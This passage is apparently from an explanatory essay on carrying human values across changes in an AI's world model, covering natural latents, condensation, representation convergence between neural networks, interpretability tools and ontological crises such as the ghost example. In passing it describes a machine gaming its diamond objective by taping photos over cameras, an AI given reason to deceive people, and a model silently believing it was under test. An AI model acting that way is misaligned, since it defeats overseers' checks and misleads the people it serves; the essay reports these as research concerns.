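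The person's concept has to be natural, but the machine's latent only has to be a mediator. This helps designers who can choose which values to write down but can't control how the machine thinks.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation will sometimes be wrong. When *ε* bits of uncertainty about the person's latent remain, the machine's best guess about it is wrong at most *ε*/2 of the time. With 0.12 bits remaining, for example, the guess is wrong at most 6% of the time.

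But that is an average over ordinary cases, and a machine that maximizes utility may not stay within them. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the stones that the machine classes as diamond is a new imitation that the person wouldn't count. This adds only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, but if the imitation is easier to make than diamond, the machine will make only the imitation. An exact translation has a similar weakness, because it holds only in situations that the agreed probabilities allow for. For example, two working cameras will both show a diamond only if there is one, but the machine could make both show a diamond that isn't there by taping photographs over their lenses.

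### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 essay *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly the same predictions aren't enough. This matters because a useful machine will predict many things better than a person does.

In their counterexample, someone sends a million random bits down a line. Alice is almost certain that the line works and the output will match the input, so her natural latent is the million-bit message. Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and the output will be random. His natural latent is empty because the input and output have nothing in common. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>50</sup>. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc also used, but their latents differ by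 a million bits.

One reader of the essay replied that this may be how things should be, since a short scientific paper can settle which of two theories of the brain is right and so change the concepts of everyone who reads it. This seems to describe learning correctly, but it doesn't help an agent that valued the message and then discovers that the line is broken.

Alice and Bob can partly repair the problem by building their latents through resampling, drawing a new copy of each observable from its probabilities given the others. In the example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but what Alice and Bob can infer about the observables from the latents' values differs by only about 100 bits on average. The essay proves a general bound of this kind, but calls it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

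Alice and Bob also have to divide the data into observables in the same way. If each of 1,000 rolls of a biased die is a separate observable, the bias isn't redundant, because nobody can tell how biased a die is from one roll. If the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are the other, the bias is approximately natural, because you can estimate it quite well from either half. The theorem doesn't specify how to divide the data, though dividing it by place or time is often the obvious choice.

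Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> become independent once you know something that each of them determines. Suppose two detectors report whether a stone is diamond, half the stones are, and the detectors disagree 1 percent of the time. All four pairs of reports are then possible. A variable determined by either report alone would need the same value for all four pairs, so it would be a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the reports independent.

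One percent of noise is therefore enough to destroy an exact natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes exact ones as "measure-zero objects", meaning that a randomly chosen distribution has essentially no chance of having one. Its companion essay, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), connects natural latents to two older measures in information theory. The Gács–Körner common information is the most information that each of two variables determines on its own, and Wyner's common information is the least that a mediator between them must contain. An exact natural latent can exist only if these are equal, and they generally aren't. They differ for every pair of jointly Gaussian variables, unless the variables are independent or one determines the other.

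Approximate natural latents are much easier to find than exact ones. If we use the first detector's report as the latent, it is an exact mediator, and the second detector leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. So in practice, the size of the errors is usually what matters.

The redundancy condition is still strict, because it requires each observable to determine the latent. A weaker version requires only that, once you have seen one observable, the other tells you almost nothing more about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever some latent meets the weaker version, another meets the stricter one with an error at most nine times as large, but other researchers found a flaw. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof, written with help from AI systems, for any two observables with finitely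 many values. The first version of this proof allowed the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, and readers later reduced this to 96. Experiments suggest that the true factor is around 2. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.001 bits might become an error of about 0.1 bits, so the result is useful mainly when the original errors are tiny.

Even where *g* exists, the theorem doesn't show how to calculate it. That requires knowing how the person recognizes the concept from the data (the function *f*<sub>1</sub>) and which of the machine's many internal variables make up its latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to natural latents.

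The most important limit for values is that people care about things that aren't natural latents. Redundancy requires evidence in at least two places, much as Massimi requires that people can infer a phenomenon from different kinds of data. A name on a plaque that has left the solar system leaves no such evidence, and the suffering of someone whom nobody hears about may not either. A person who cares about these things has a valid utility function, but it depends on latents that a machine could lack while making the same predictions.

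### Condensation

A natural latent captures what a group of observables have in common, but a world model contains many concepts that apply to different and overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with all of them at once. Like the theory of natural latents, it is meant to show when two agents will arrive at the same concepts.

Demski's 2025 essay *Condensation* explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags that show which questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of the visitor's questions, and wants to fetch as little text as possible.

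It is better to write one notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, than to write a separate notebook for each question. With separate notebooks, a visitor who asks about both subjects would get the same explanation twice. Ordinary data compression would make the whole set of notebooks as short as possible, but the clerk might then have to decode all of them to answer one question.

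In the mathematical version, the questions are variables that the agents already share. Eisenstat calls these given variables, and they need not be observables. The notebooks are latents, and the tags are the contribution relation, which specifies which given variables each latent contributes to. The latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it.

The score of a set of questions is the amount of information in all the latents that contribute to any of them. If latent A has all of latent B's tags and more, the clerk fetches A whenever B is fetched, so B only needs to contain what is not already in A. The score cannot be lower than the amount of information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

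Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin toss chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Three more tosses then choose three words from that topic, which are "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. We can store each word separately, at two bits per word. Or we can store the topic once, tag it for all three words, and add one bit per word to say which of the topic's two words it is. Or we can make a mistake and tag the topic only for words 2 and 3, in which case we have to store word 1 in full. The scores, in bits, are:

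| Question | Minimum | Words stored separately | Topic tagged for all three words | Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the scheme that tags the topic for all three words reaches the minimum every time. The score therefore favors both finding the topic and identifying which words it is about.

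### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem compares two condensations of the same given variables. For any group of these variables, each condensation has a collection of latents that contribute to every variable in the group. If both condensations are perfect, the two collections determine each other. In Kirchner's example, any perfect condensation of the words must have something equivalent to the topic among the latents that contribute to all three words.

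The theorem matches collections of latents, not individual ones. Suppose that, for word 1, Alice records whether it is in the set {"cat", "hammer"}, while Bob records whether it is in {"cat", "saw"}. Either record combined with the topic identifies the word, so both condensations are perfect. But you can't infer anything about Bob's record from Alice's alone. If Alice's utility function depends on her record, Bob can still use that function, but he has to rewrite it in terms of both his record and the topic.

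The theorem also has an approximate version for imperfect condensations. Information that belongs to one collection in Alice's system may be partly in neighboring latents in Bob's, so recovering her latents usually requires a somewhat larger collection of his. The remaining uncertainty depends on how well the given variables reveal the latents and how closely the latents follow the independence pattern that perfect condensation requires.

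Both theories assume that the agents share some variables and agree on their probabilities, and neither explains how the agents come to share them. The theories are also closely connected. If several observables have a natural latent, we can turn it into a good condensation by tagging it for all of them and storing the remaining details of each observable separately. Conversely, if we choose some of the given variables in a good condensation and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them, we get a weaker kind of natural latent. We can recover it when any one of the chosen variables is missing, but not always from one variable alone.

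Condensation describes much more of a world model than natural latents do, because it includes concepts that apply to only some of the variables and details that belong to just one. But it also requires more of the second agent. Alice's natural latent carries over to Bob's model as long as Bob's latent is a mediator, whereas the two-way match in the objectivity theorem requires both agents to organize their information well. A machine that predicts accurately from a tangled model could satisfy the assumption about natural latents but not the one about condensation.

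Demski raises other doubts about the theory as a model of thought. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it, and the rule that the clerk fetches every tagged notebook seems artificial, although the results depend on it. Some data also has no good condensation, even approximately. Suppose we toss two coins, then set a third to heads if they match and tails if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, so no pair shares information that could go in a shared notebook. Storing the coins separately takes three bits, but two bits are enough for all three, because any two coins determine the third.

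According to Demski, Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. The mathematics is more objective than this aim suggests, because it gives conditions under which the right latents are unique apart from their labels. This uniqueness is an advantage for specifying stable values, provided the conditions hold.

### Concepts that match only a few to one

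Eisenstat has since been looking for conditions that are easier to apply than perfection but still give a simple match between two agents' concepts. The most developed proposal, almost perfect condensation, requires that you can recover each latent from any large enough share of the variables it contributes to. How well the concepts match then depends on whether the latents are well separated, meaning that no two of them contribute to nearly the same variables:

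- If the latents in both systems are well separated, they match one to one.
- If they are well separated in only one system, each of them matches a group of latents in the other.
- If they aren't well separated in either system, a small set of latents in one system determines each latent in the other.

In the clearest example so far, which is artificial, a collection of dice have different unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice. With enough observations of each die, the biases are the latents, and each bias contributes to the observations that involve its die.

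A random walk shows how a few concepts in one model, rather than just one, can correspond to a single concept in another. Suppose someone takes 1,000 steps, each randomly to the left or right, and the given variables are the positions after each step. The position at any moment is a mediator between everything before it and everything after it. We can therefore organize the walk by recording the position at one step, which divides the walk in two, and then dividing each part the same way until no part can be divided further.

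The choice of where to cut is arbitrary. Alice might make her first cut at step 500, while Bob makes his at step 400 and then cuts the second part at step 700. None of Bob's latents corresponds to Alice's position at step 500. He can typically estimate that position to within about 8 steps from his positions at steps 400 and 700, and to within about 6 if his next cut is at step 550. A few of his latents nearly determine one of hers. If Alice cares about the position at step 500, Bob can translate her utility function with a small error, but he can't do it by finding his own version of her concept.

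Concepts in ordinary scenes may overlap in the same way. A picture of a tree could have one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for each branch. If the branches are small, you can infer the overall shape without seeing any particular branch, and the latents separate cleanly. If a branch makes up a large part of the tree, information about the branch is also information about the overall shape, and two observers might divide it differently. Some physical systems have no gap between large and small scales. In a standard model of a magnet near its critical temperature, regions of one orientation contain islands of the other, which contain smaller islands, and so on. Physicists have several schemes for summarizing such a system with coarser variables, and nobody has yet worked out what the objectivity theorem implies about how the variables of two schemes correspond.

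Much of this is still a research program. Eisenstat has proved the objectivity theorem, but has described the consequences for almost perfect condensation only informally. The theory needs more realistic examples and doesn't give a procedure for finding a good condensation. Kirchner calculated scores for concepts from small language models, but didn't test the theorem's prediction that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

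## Do trained neural networks arrive at the same concepts?

The theorem about natural latents applies to agents that make the same predictions, and condensation also requires both agents to organize their information well. Whether real neural networks come close to meeting these conditions is an empirical question. Researchers have compared many separately trained networks, and people often take the results to support three different claims:

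- **Similar geometry:** Two networks treat the same inputs as alike. For example, both place a picture of a diamond nearer to a sapphire than to a bicycle.
- **The same concepts:** Each network has a variable for diamond, and the two variables match.
- **The same behavior in new situations:** The two variables still agree about stones unlike any in the training data.

Designers who want to transfer a utility function from one network to another need the two networks' concepts to keep matching in new situations, but most of the experiments measure the geometry of the networks' representations.

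### The platonic representation hypothesis

Much of this work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of that world.

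A network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. You can't compare the vectors of two networks directly, because the numbers in one list have no fixed relation to those in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. If *N*<sub>1</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>2</sub>(*i*) are the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in each network, the score for *n* inputs is

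$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

This is 1 if the networks always agree about the nearest neighbors.

Huh and colleagues applied the score to 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks matched each other more closely than weaker models did. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models.

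The best match between a language model and a vision model scored only 0.16, meaning the two shared on average 1.6 of each picture's ten nearest neighbors. With ten neighbors drawn from about a thousand pictures, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They also describe an idealized world in which networks would converge. In this world, every observation is a one-to-one function of some underlying event, so a picture and its caption both contain everything about the event. Networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, and under some further conditions, the inner product of the vectors for *a* and *b* approaches

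$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. This measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. A one-to-one change of format doesn't alter the probabilities, so a network that sees pictures and a network that reads captions end up with the same inner products.

Real observations leave out information. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They found that more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models, which suggests that missing information accounts for some of the gap. This limit matters for values because many of the things people care about are also hard to show in a picture.

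Even in the idealized world, the inner products wouldn't show which concepts a network uses. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every inner product the same, so two networks could have identical geometry but use different directions for everything they represent.

### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks might also get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. When a network's vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, some scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

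The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows how high a score can get by chance. The corrected score is zero unless the original exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores, and a perfect match still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the original experiment. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global score that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the score based on nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, but they found no systematic increase in the corrected global scores as models grew.

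Some researchers conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbors, but not in how far apart they place those neighbors. Suppose an agent values anything within a certain distance of a sample diamond in its network's representation. Another network might place the same stones nearest to the sample and still put the boundary in a different place.

The split between local and global agreement may be less sharp than this suggests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also compares a skeleton of links that connects the whole set of inputs. When two networks only have to give linked inputs roughly the same similarity, larger vision models generally agree better at both scales. Agreement weakens at both scales as the tolerance for differences shrinks. Of the 204 pairs, 196 showed significant global agreement at a tolerance of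 0.001, but only 123 did at 0.0001.

Some of the similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and reports an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture and concludes that training makes them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA rises with network width, so part of the higher figure may be an artifact. Either way, a high score doesn't show that two networks have learned the same things about the world.

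There is also no consensus, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), about what the representations are converging to.

### Translation without paired examples

If two networks have a similar enough geometry, we should be able to find a map between them without knowing which vectors correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text encoders, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million vectors from each of two encoders. The two sets come from different passages, so they contain no matching pairs.

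The method passes vectors from both encoders through a common intermediate space. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network misclassifies as genuine. The translator also has to preserve the similarities between vectors and, as in de Blanc's method, return each vector to nearly its starting point after a round trip.

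To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of the 8,191 other candidates. On new passages from the same source as the training text, this happened 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the encoders. Some pairs of encoders shared an underlying model, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. But the method worked about as well for encoders with different underlying models, whose untranslated vectors almost never matched.

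This is good evidence that text encoders share a geometry with few symmetries. The structure was usually enough to find the right map, unlike with the coin in the closed box. Success also depended on the details of the method. For one pair of encoders, removing the requirement to preserve similarities reduced the accuracy from 91 percent to zero. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

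The translations were much less accurate on medical records. For encoders built on different models, the closest candidate was the right one between 1 and 60 percent of the time. When translating from an encoder called GTR to one called E5, accuracy fell from 84 percent on ordinary text to 1 percent on medical records. But the average cosine similarity to the correct vector (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. So a translated vector can be close to the right one but not close enough to identify the record.

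Jha and colleagues emphasize that translated vectors still carry information about diseases, including one that never appeared in the translator's training text. But a translation that preserves a text's general subject might lose the distinctions a utility function depends on. For example, an agent that treats patients needs to know which patient has the disease.

### Do the same features recur?

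Geometry doesn't determine what a network's variables mean. Suppose a variable responds to both diamonds and moissanite. It might stand for "diamond", in which case its response to moissanite is an error, or it might stand for "diamond or moissanite", in which case both responses are correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity scores used to support the platonic hypothesis can't resolve it.

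A more direct approach is to extract concepts from networks and compare them. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers work out what each feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. If a network had one correct list of concepts and the tool found it, repeated runs should give roughly the same list.

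To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once by the pattern each feature detects and once by the pattern it adds back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

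The Pythia autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 features. Those for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent. Training more autoencoders helped only a little. Among nine trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest available match responded to fragments inside longer words. The result depends on the kind of autoencoder, and an older design was more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used shorter lists of features, had found more than 90 percent of them shared.

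These experiments varied the autoencoder and kept the language model fixed. They show that different autoencoders can find different features in the same model, but they don't show that two language models have different concepts. If designers find a "diamond" feature in one network and not in another, the second network may still represent diamonds.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict text. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, though, they reflect small subspaces that do recur, apparently described along different axes each time. As with Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, a utility function that depends on one unstable feature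 might still carry over if the designers rewrote it in terms of the whole group.

Other researchers think the original network is easier to read than the autoencoders suggest. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people misread the evidence from a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron helped persuade many people that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentage depends on how strong a response must be to count and on how one job is defined.

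Cammarata's most relevant finding for values is that a small version of an image network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had neurons for specific kinds. The versions differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If this is typical, moving to a larger network would often be a refinement, one of the easier changes for a utility function to survive. But two networks may have neurons for different things even if every neuron in both is readable.

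### Reading concepts in late 2026

Two leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The Anthropic team now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less by reading what a model writes.

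Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

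The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. As with the relabeled chemistry textbook, if the first copy wrote "nitrogen" for carbon and the second read it the same way, the reconstruction would be just as accurate. Such a swap is less likely here because both copies start out using English in the ordinary way, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

According to Lindsey, such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A monitor can be useful even if it misses some problems, but a tool used to define a utility function would need to be more reliable, because the agent could exploit its errors just as it could exploit errors in a reward signal.

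### Concepts in unfamiliar situations

Researchers could test whether concepts still match outside the training data by finding the "diamond" variable in each of two networks using ordinary stones, then showing both networks a new imitation. Only some of the evidence described so far comes close to this test. *Convergence Without Understanding* finds that language models with similar representations can still disagree in their reasoning. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual systems are similar across species while the brain regions for planning and deciding differ. This finding is a reason not to infer similar behavior from similar representations, but the paper doesn't test whether a particular concept still matches in new cases.

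The translator was much less accurate on medical records, which were outside its training data. The drop may come from the translator rather than from a difference between the encoders' concepts, since a translator trained on medical text might have found a good match.

Most of these experiments also use networks that process pictures or text, whereas an agent's world model has to predict the effects of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for such models. Even if two world models classified every new stone the same way, they might not classify the stones as people do. For example, networks that learned about diamonds from photographs could all classify moissanite as diamond.

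## What should an agent do when something it values has no counterpart?

Even a perfect method for matching concepts fails when the better model has no counterpart for something the agent values. The agent then has to decide what, if anything, should replace it. Learning more about the world doesn't settle this, because the agent may already know every relevant fact. The same difficulty arises, less obviously, in milder cases where the valued thing survives but its boundaries become less clear.

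### Carbon-14, chimpanzees and ghosts

Before the diamond machine learned about neutrons, it had no reason to ask which kinds of carbon it wanted. It now knows that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, so half the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The machine could define "carbon" as every atom with six protons, or it could exclude carbon-14. Both definitions fit everything its builders told it, and no experiment can show which is right, since the machine already knows the physics.

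Arbital compares this problem to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who think only about whole human minds can treat "person" as all or nothing. Once they think of minds as having parts, they notice that chimpanzees have some of those parts. Chimpanzees feel empathy and can plan toward a goal, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no recursive language, which lets people nest one phrase inside another. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees.

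Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions or abilities favors one side of that disagreement. A definition that requires recursive language, for example, excludes chimpanzees. Rebinding is therefore a question of value as well as of translation, and an engineer who writes such a definition while updating a machine's world model has made a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

Part of the problem may still be purely technical. Even if carbon had only one isotope, the machine would need a rule that connects its old word "carbon" to nuclei with six protons. Arbital suggests researchers might solve this part separately, then look for ways to identify the doubtful cases and ask someone about them.

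Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy gives an AI less to start from. The diamond machine can start from a clear case of carbon, and people can start from clear cases of persons. But if the AI's better model contains nothing that is even roughly a ghost, the AI has to ask whether the person's concern should transfer to anything at all.

Demski makes the case harder by imagining someone who justifies almost all of morality, including honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives, as a way to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. On learning that the ancestors no longer exist in any form, this person might:

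- give up the values that depended on the ancestors and keep only the rest
- keep all the same values without the ancestors as a reason
- keep them all, but treat "making the ancestors happy" as a more abstract idea
- keep most of them and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted.

All four responses accept the same facts, but they rank the same ghost-free worlds differently. Someone who gives the first response might stop minding lies, while someone who gives the second wouldn't. *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers on this subject usually pick examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The ancestor example is useful because the right resolution isn't obvious.

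### A translator that reports errors

Wentworth thinks there is probably a general method for finding correspondences between models, and that it should return an error in the ghost case. An error is much safer than a wrong answer. A translator that always had to return something might match "happy ghosts" to people's belief that the ghosts are happy, and the AI would then have a reason to deceive them. Wentworth expects errors to be fairly rare, assuming that most of what people care about corresponds to patterns that very different minds would also recognize.

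If a person has many other values, the AI could perhaps ignore the error and act on those. But for the person who worships their ancestors, the error would also affect honesty and family loyalty, so an AI that skipped every undefined value would serve them badly. Wentworth accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors.

People's values also seem to be only partly defined in their everyday ontology, even without a change of model, as Wei Dai points out in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. Dai's example is a choice that affects an unimaginably large number of people, and Dai's own response to it is "I don't know". In other strange cases people may give an essentially random answer, which is worse for an AI trying to learn from them because it looks just like a real one.

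### Learning how people would want to revise their concepts

Demski objects to treating the problem as one of translation. How to replace a lost concept depends on the standards of the person who held it, so designers shouldn't impose a method from outside. People often learn that something they valued wasn't real, and they regard some responses as wiser than others. Demski wants the AI to learn which responses people would endorse, which may differ from how they actually respond. For example, someone might react to a loss with despair and later consider that a mistake.

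He also thinks the AI should use the person's prior (the probabilities they start from before seeing the evidence) as well as their values. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust this belief, the AI may make plans that the person has good reason to reject, even if its values are exactly right. If the person does trust the AI's way of learning about the world, an AI that reasons from the person's prior will trust it too, so it loses nothing by using that prior.

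Many readers disliked an earlier version of this idea because human beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one taken from their behavior or brains.

This handles the simple ghost case well. A believer's prior usually gives some probability to there being no ghosts, and the AI can ask what the believer would want in that case. The ancestor worshipper is harder to help because they might not trust their own reaction. They would want to think for a long time, perhaps with philosophical help, before anyone took it as a guide to what they really value, so an AI shouldn't predict only their first reaction. Demski's proposal identifies a better target, but most of the work of learning it remains to be done.

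Demski also discusses depression, which is real but may not be a single thing. Many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. An AI could model every symptom without having a variable for depression. Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever models people believe track depression well. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over your own, even if you don't follow the psychiatrist's theory. The same test would work badly for ghosts, because a believer might trust a medium for similar reasons.

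### Does the person lose anything?

Some people deny that the ghost case is a crisis. A person can want ghosts to be happy, if there are any, without believing in them. Most of the person's other values never depended on ghosts, so someone who learns that ghosts don't exist will still protect their family as before.

We can write this as a sum. Let *p* be the probability that ghosts exist, *G(a)* the good that action *a* does them if they exist, and *F(a)* the good it does in every other way:

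$$EU(a) = p\,G(a) + F(a)$$

As *p* falls toward zero, the second term dominates, so the AI can gradually stop acting for the ghosts' sake without having to decide what "ghost" refers to in its new model. This seems right for anyone whose values are a sum of this kind.

The ancestor worshipper may be different. If honesty matters to them only because it pleases the ancestors, it belongs in *G* and not in *F*. In the extreme case, *F(a)* is zero for every action. An AI serving this person would then do everything for the sake of ghosts that almost certainly don't exist, much like the machine that cares only about fundamental carbon. If *p* were exactly zero, every action would be equally good.

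A reader of Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a religious version of this problem. Someone who always puts God's wishes first and uses their other preferences only to break ties will hardly ever need those other preferences. If they stop believing in God, they have to base every decision on preferences they have barely used.

Others argue that people never had precise values to translate. In one comparison, asking for someone's true values is like asking for the true fraction that approximates pi. The fraction 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, so which is better depends on what you need it for. Similarly, we could describe a person who lights incense as trying to please ghosts, fitting in with the neighbors or enjoying the smell. Ghosts don't exist, so something else must explain the behavior, and part of that explanation may be a value that the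 AI can serve.

Wentworth replies that vagueness doesn't remove the problem, because people who can't rank every pair of outcomes still rank some of them using concepts from their own models. This seems correct. A believer might also deny that they had wanted to fit in all along, so the AI would still have to choose between rival accounts of what they value.

### Rescuing the old value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when something we value turns out to consist of smaller parts, we should value the parts as we valued the whole unless there is some further reason to change.

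Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them conclude that heat doesn't exist, because picturing particles in motion doesn't give anyone a warm feeling. He answers that their bath water is still hot, and that they have simply learned what its heat consists of. Telling them "there is no such thing as heat" amounts to advising them to stop caring about warm things, even though it sounds like a discovery in physics.

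Consistency alone doesn't show that this is bad advice. An agent that values the motion of particles as it used to value warmth is consistent, and so is one that has given up on warmth. Neither would want to become the other. Yudkowsky is appealing to people who haven't yet decided which to be. It would be strange for them to end up valuing nothing because the universe didn't match their first picture of it. They could decide by imagining what they would have valued if they had always known the truth.

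The default gives less guidance when the old concept covered several things. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, it would have to decide whether to value two physical properties or change its mind about one of them.

The default doesn't apply to ghosts, because they don't consist of anything. But Yudkowsky has another suggestion for values that grew out of a factual mistake. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose the species had adopted this theory and decided that caloric made warmth good. When it learned that there was no caloric, it should go back to the feelings it had before it adopted the theory and connect them to what is really there. It would be silly to start valuing the most similar thing instead, such as electricity.

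Someone who believes goodness is whatever God commands, and then loses their faith, has a similar choice. They could despair, look for the nearest substitute for God, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted that belief. For the ancestor worshipper, the third option might mean asking what the rituals expressed. If they expressed gratitude to their parents or a wish to keep promises to the dead, the worshipper can still honor their parents' memory and keep the promises. This looks like the best answer to the ghost case so far, because it explains why some substitutes are better than others.

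It is hard to know how far back to go, and Yudkowsky leaves the choice open. He observes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about the movement against slavery. People who discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might therefore lose their belief in equal rights. But if they kept all their explicit moral theories, they would keep many that are incoherent or cruel.

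### Perhaps there is no principled answer

Dai is less confident that a rescue is possible. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, using a world model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics. The utility function can't process its new inputs, and the robot crashes.

Dai thinks people avoid the robot's fate by never really making the switch. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics only to improve certain predictions, so they never have to decide exactly which patterns of particles are pain, or which pattern is oneself. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it will work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries.

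People also dislike moral arbitrariness, so they will want a principled translation into the new model. Dai suspects that there may not be one, since evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal. A reader answered that the robot's problem has too many solutions, because many translations would keep it collecting coins in its usual surroundings. Both could be right, because if many translations work equally well, people may have no principled reason to pick one.

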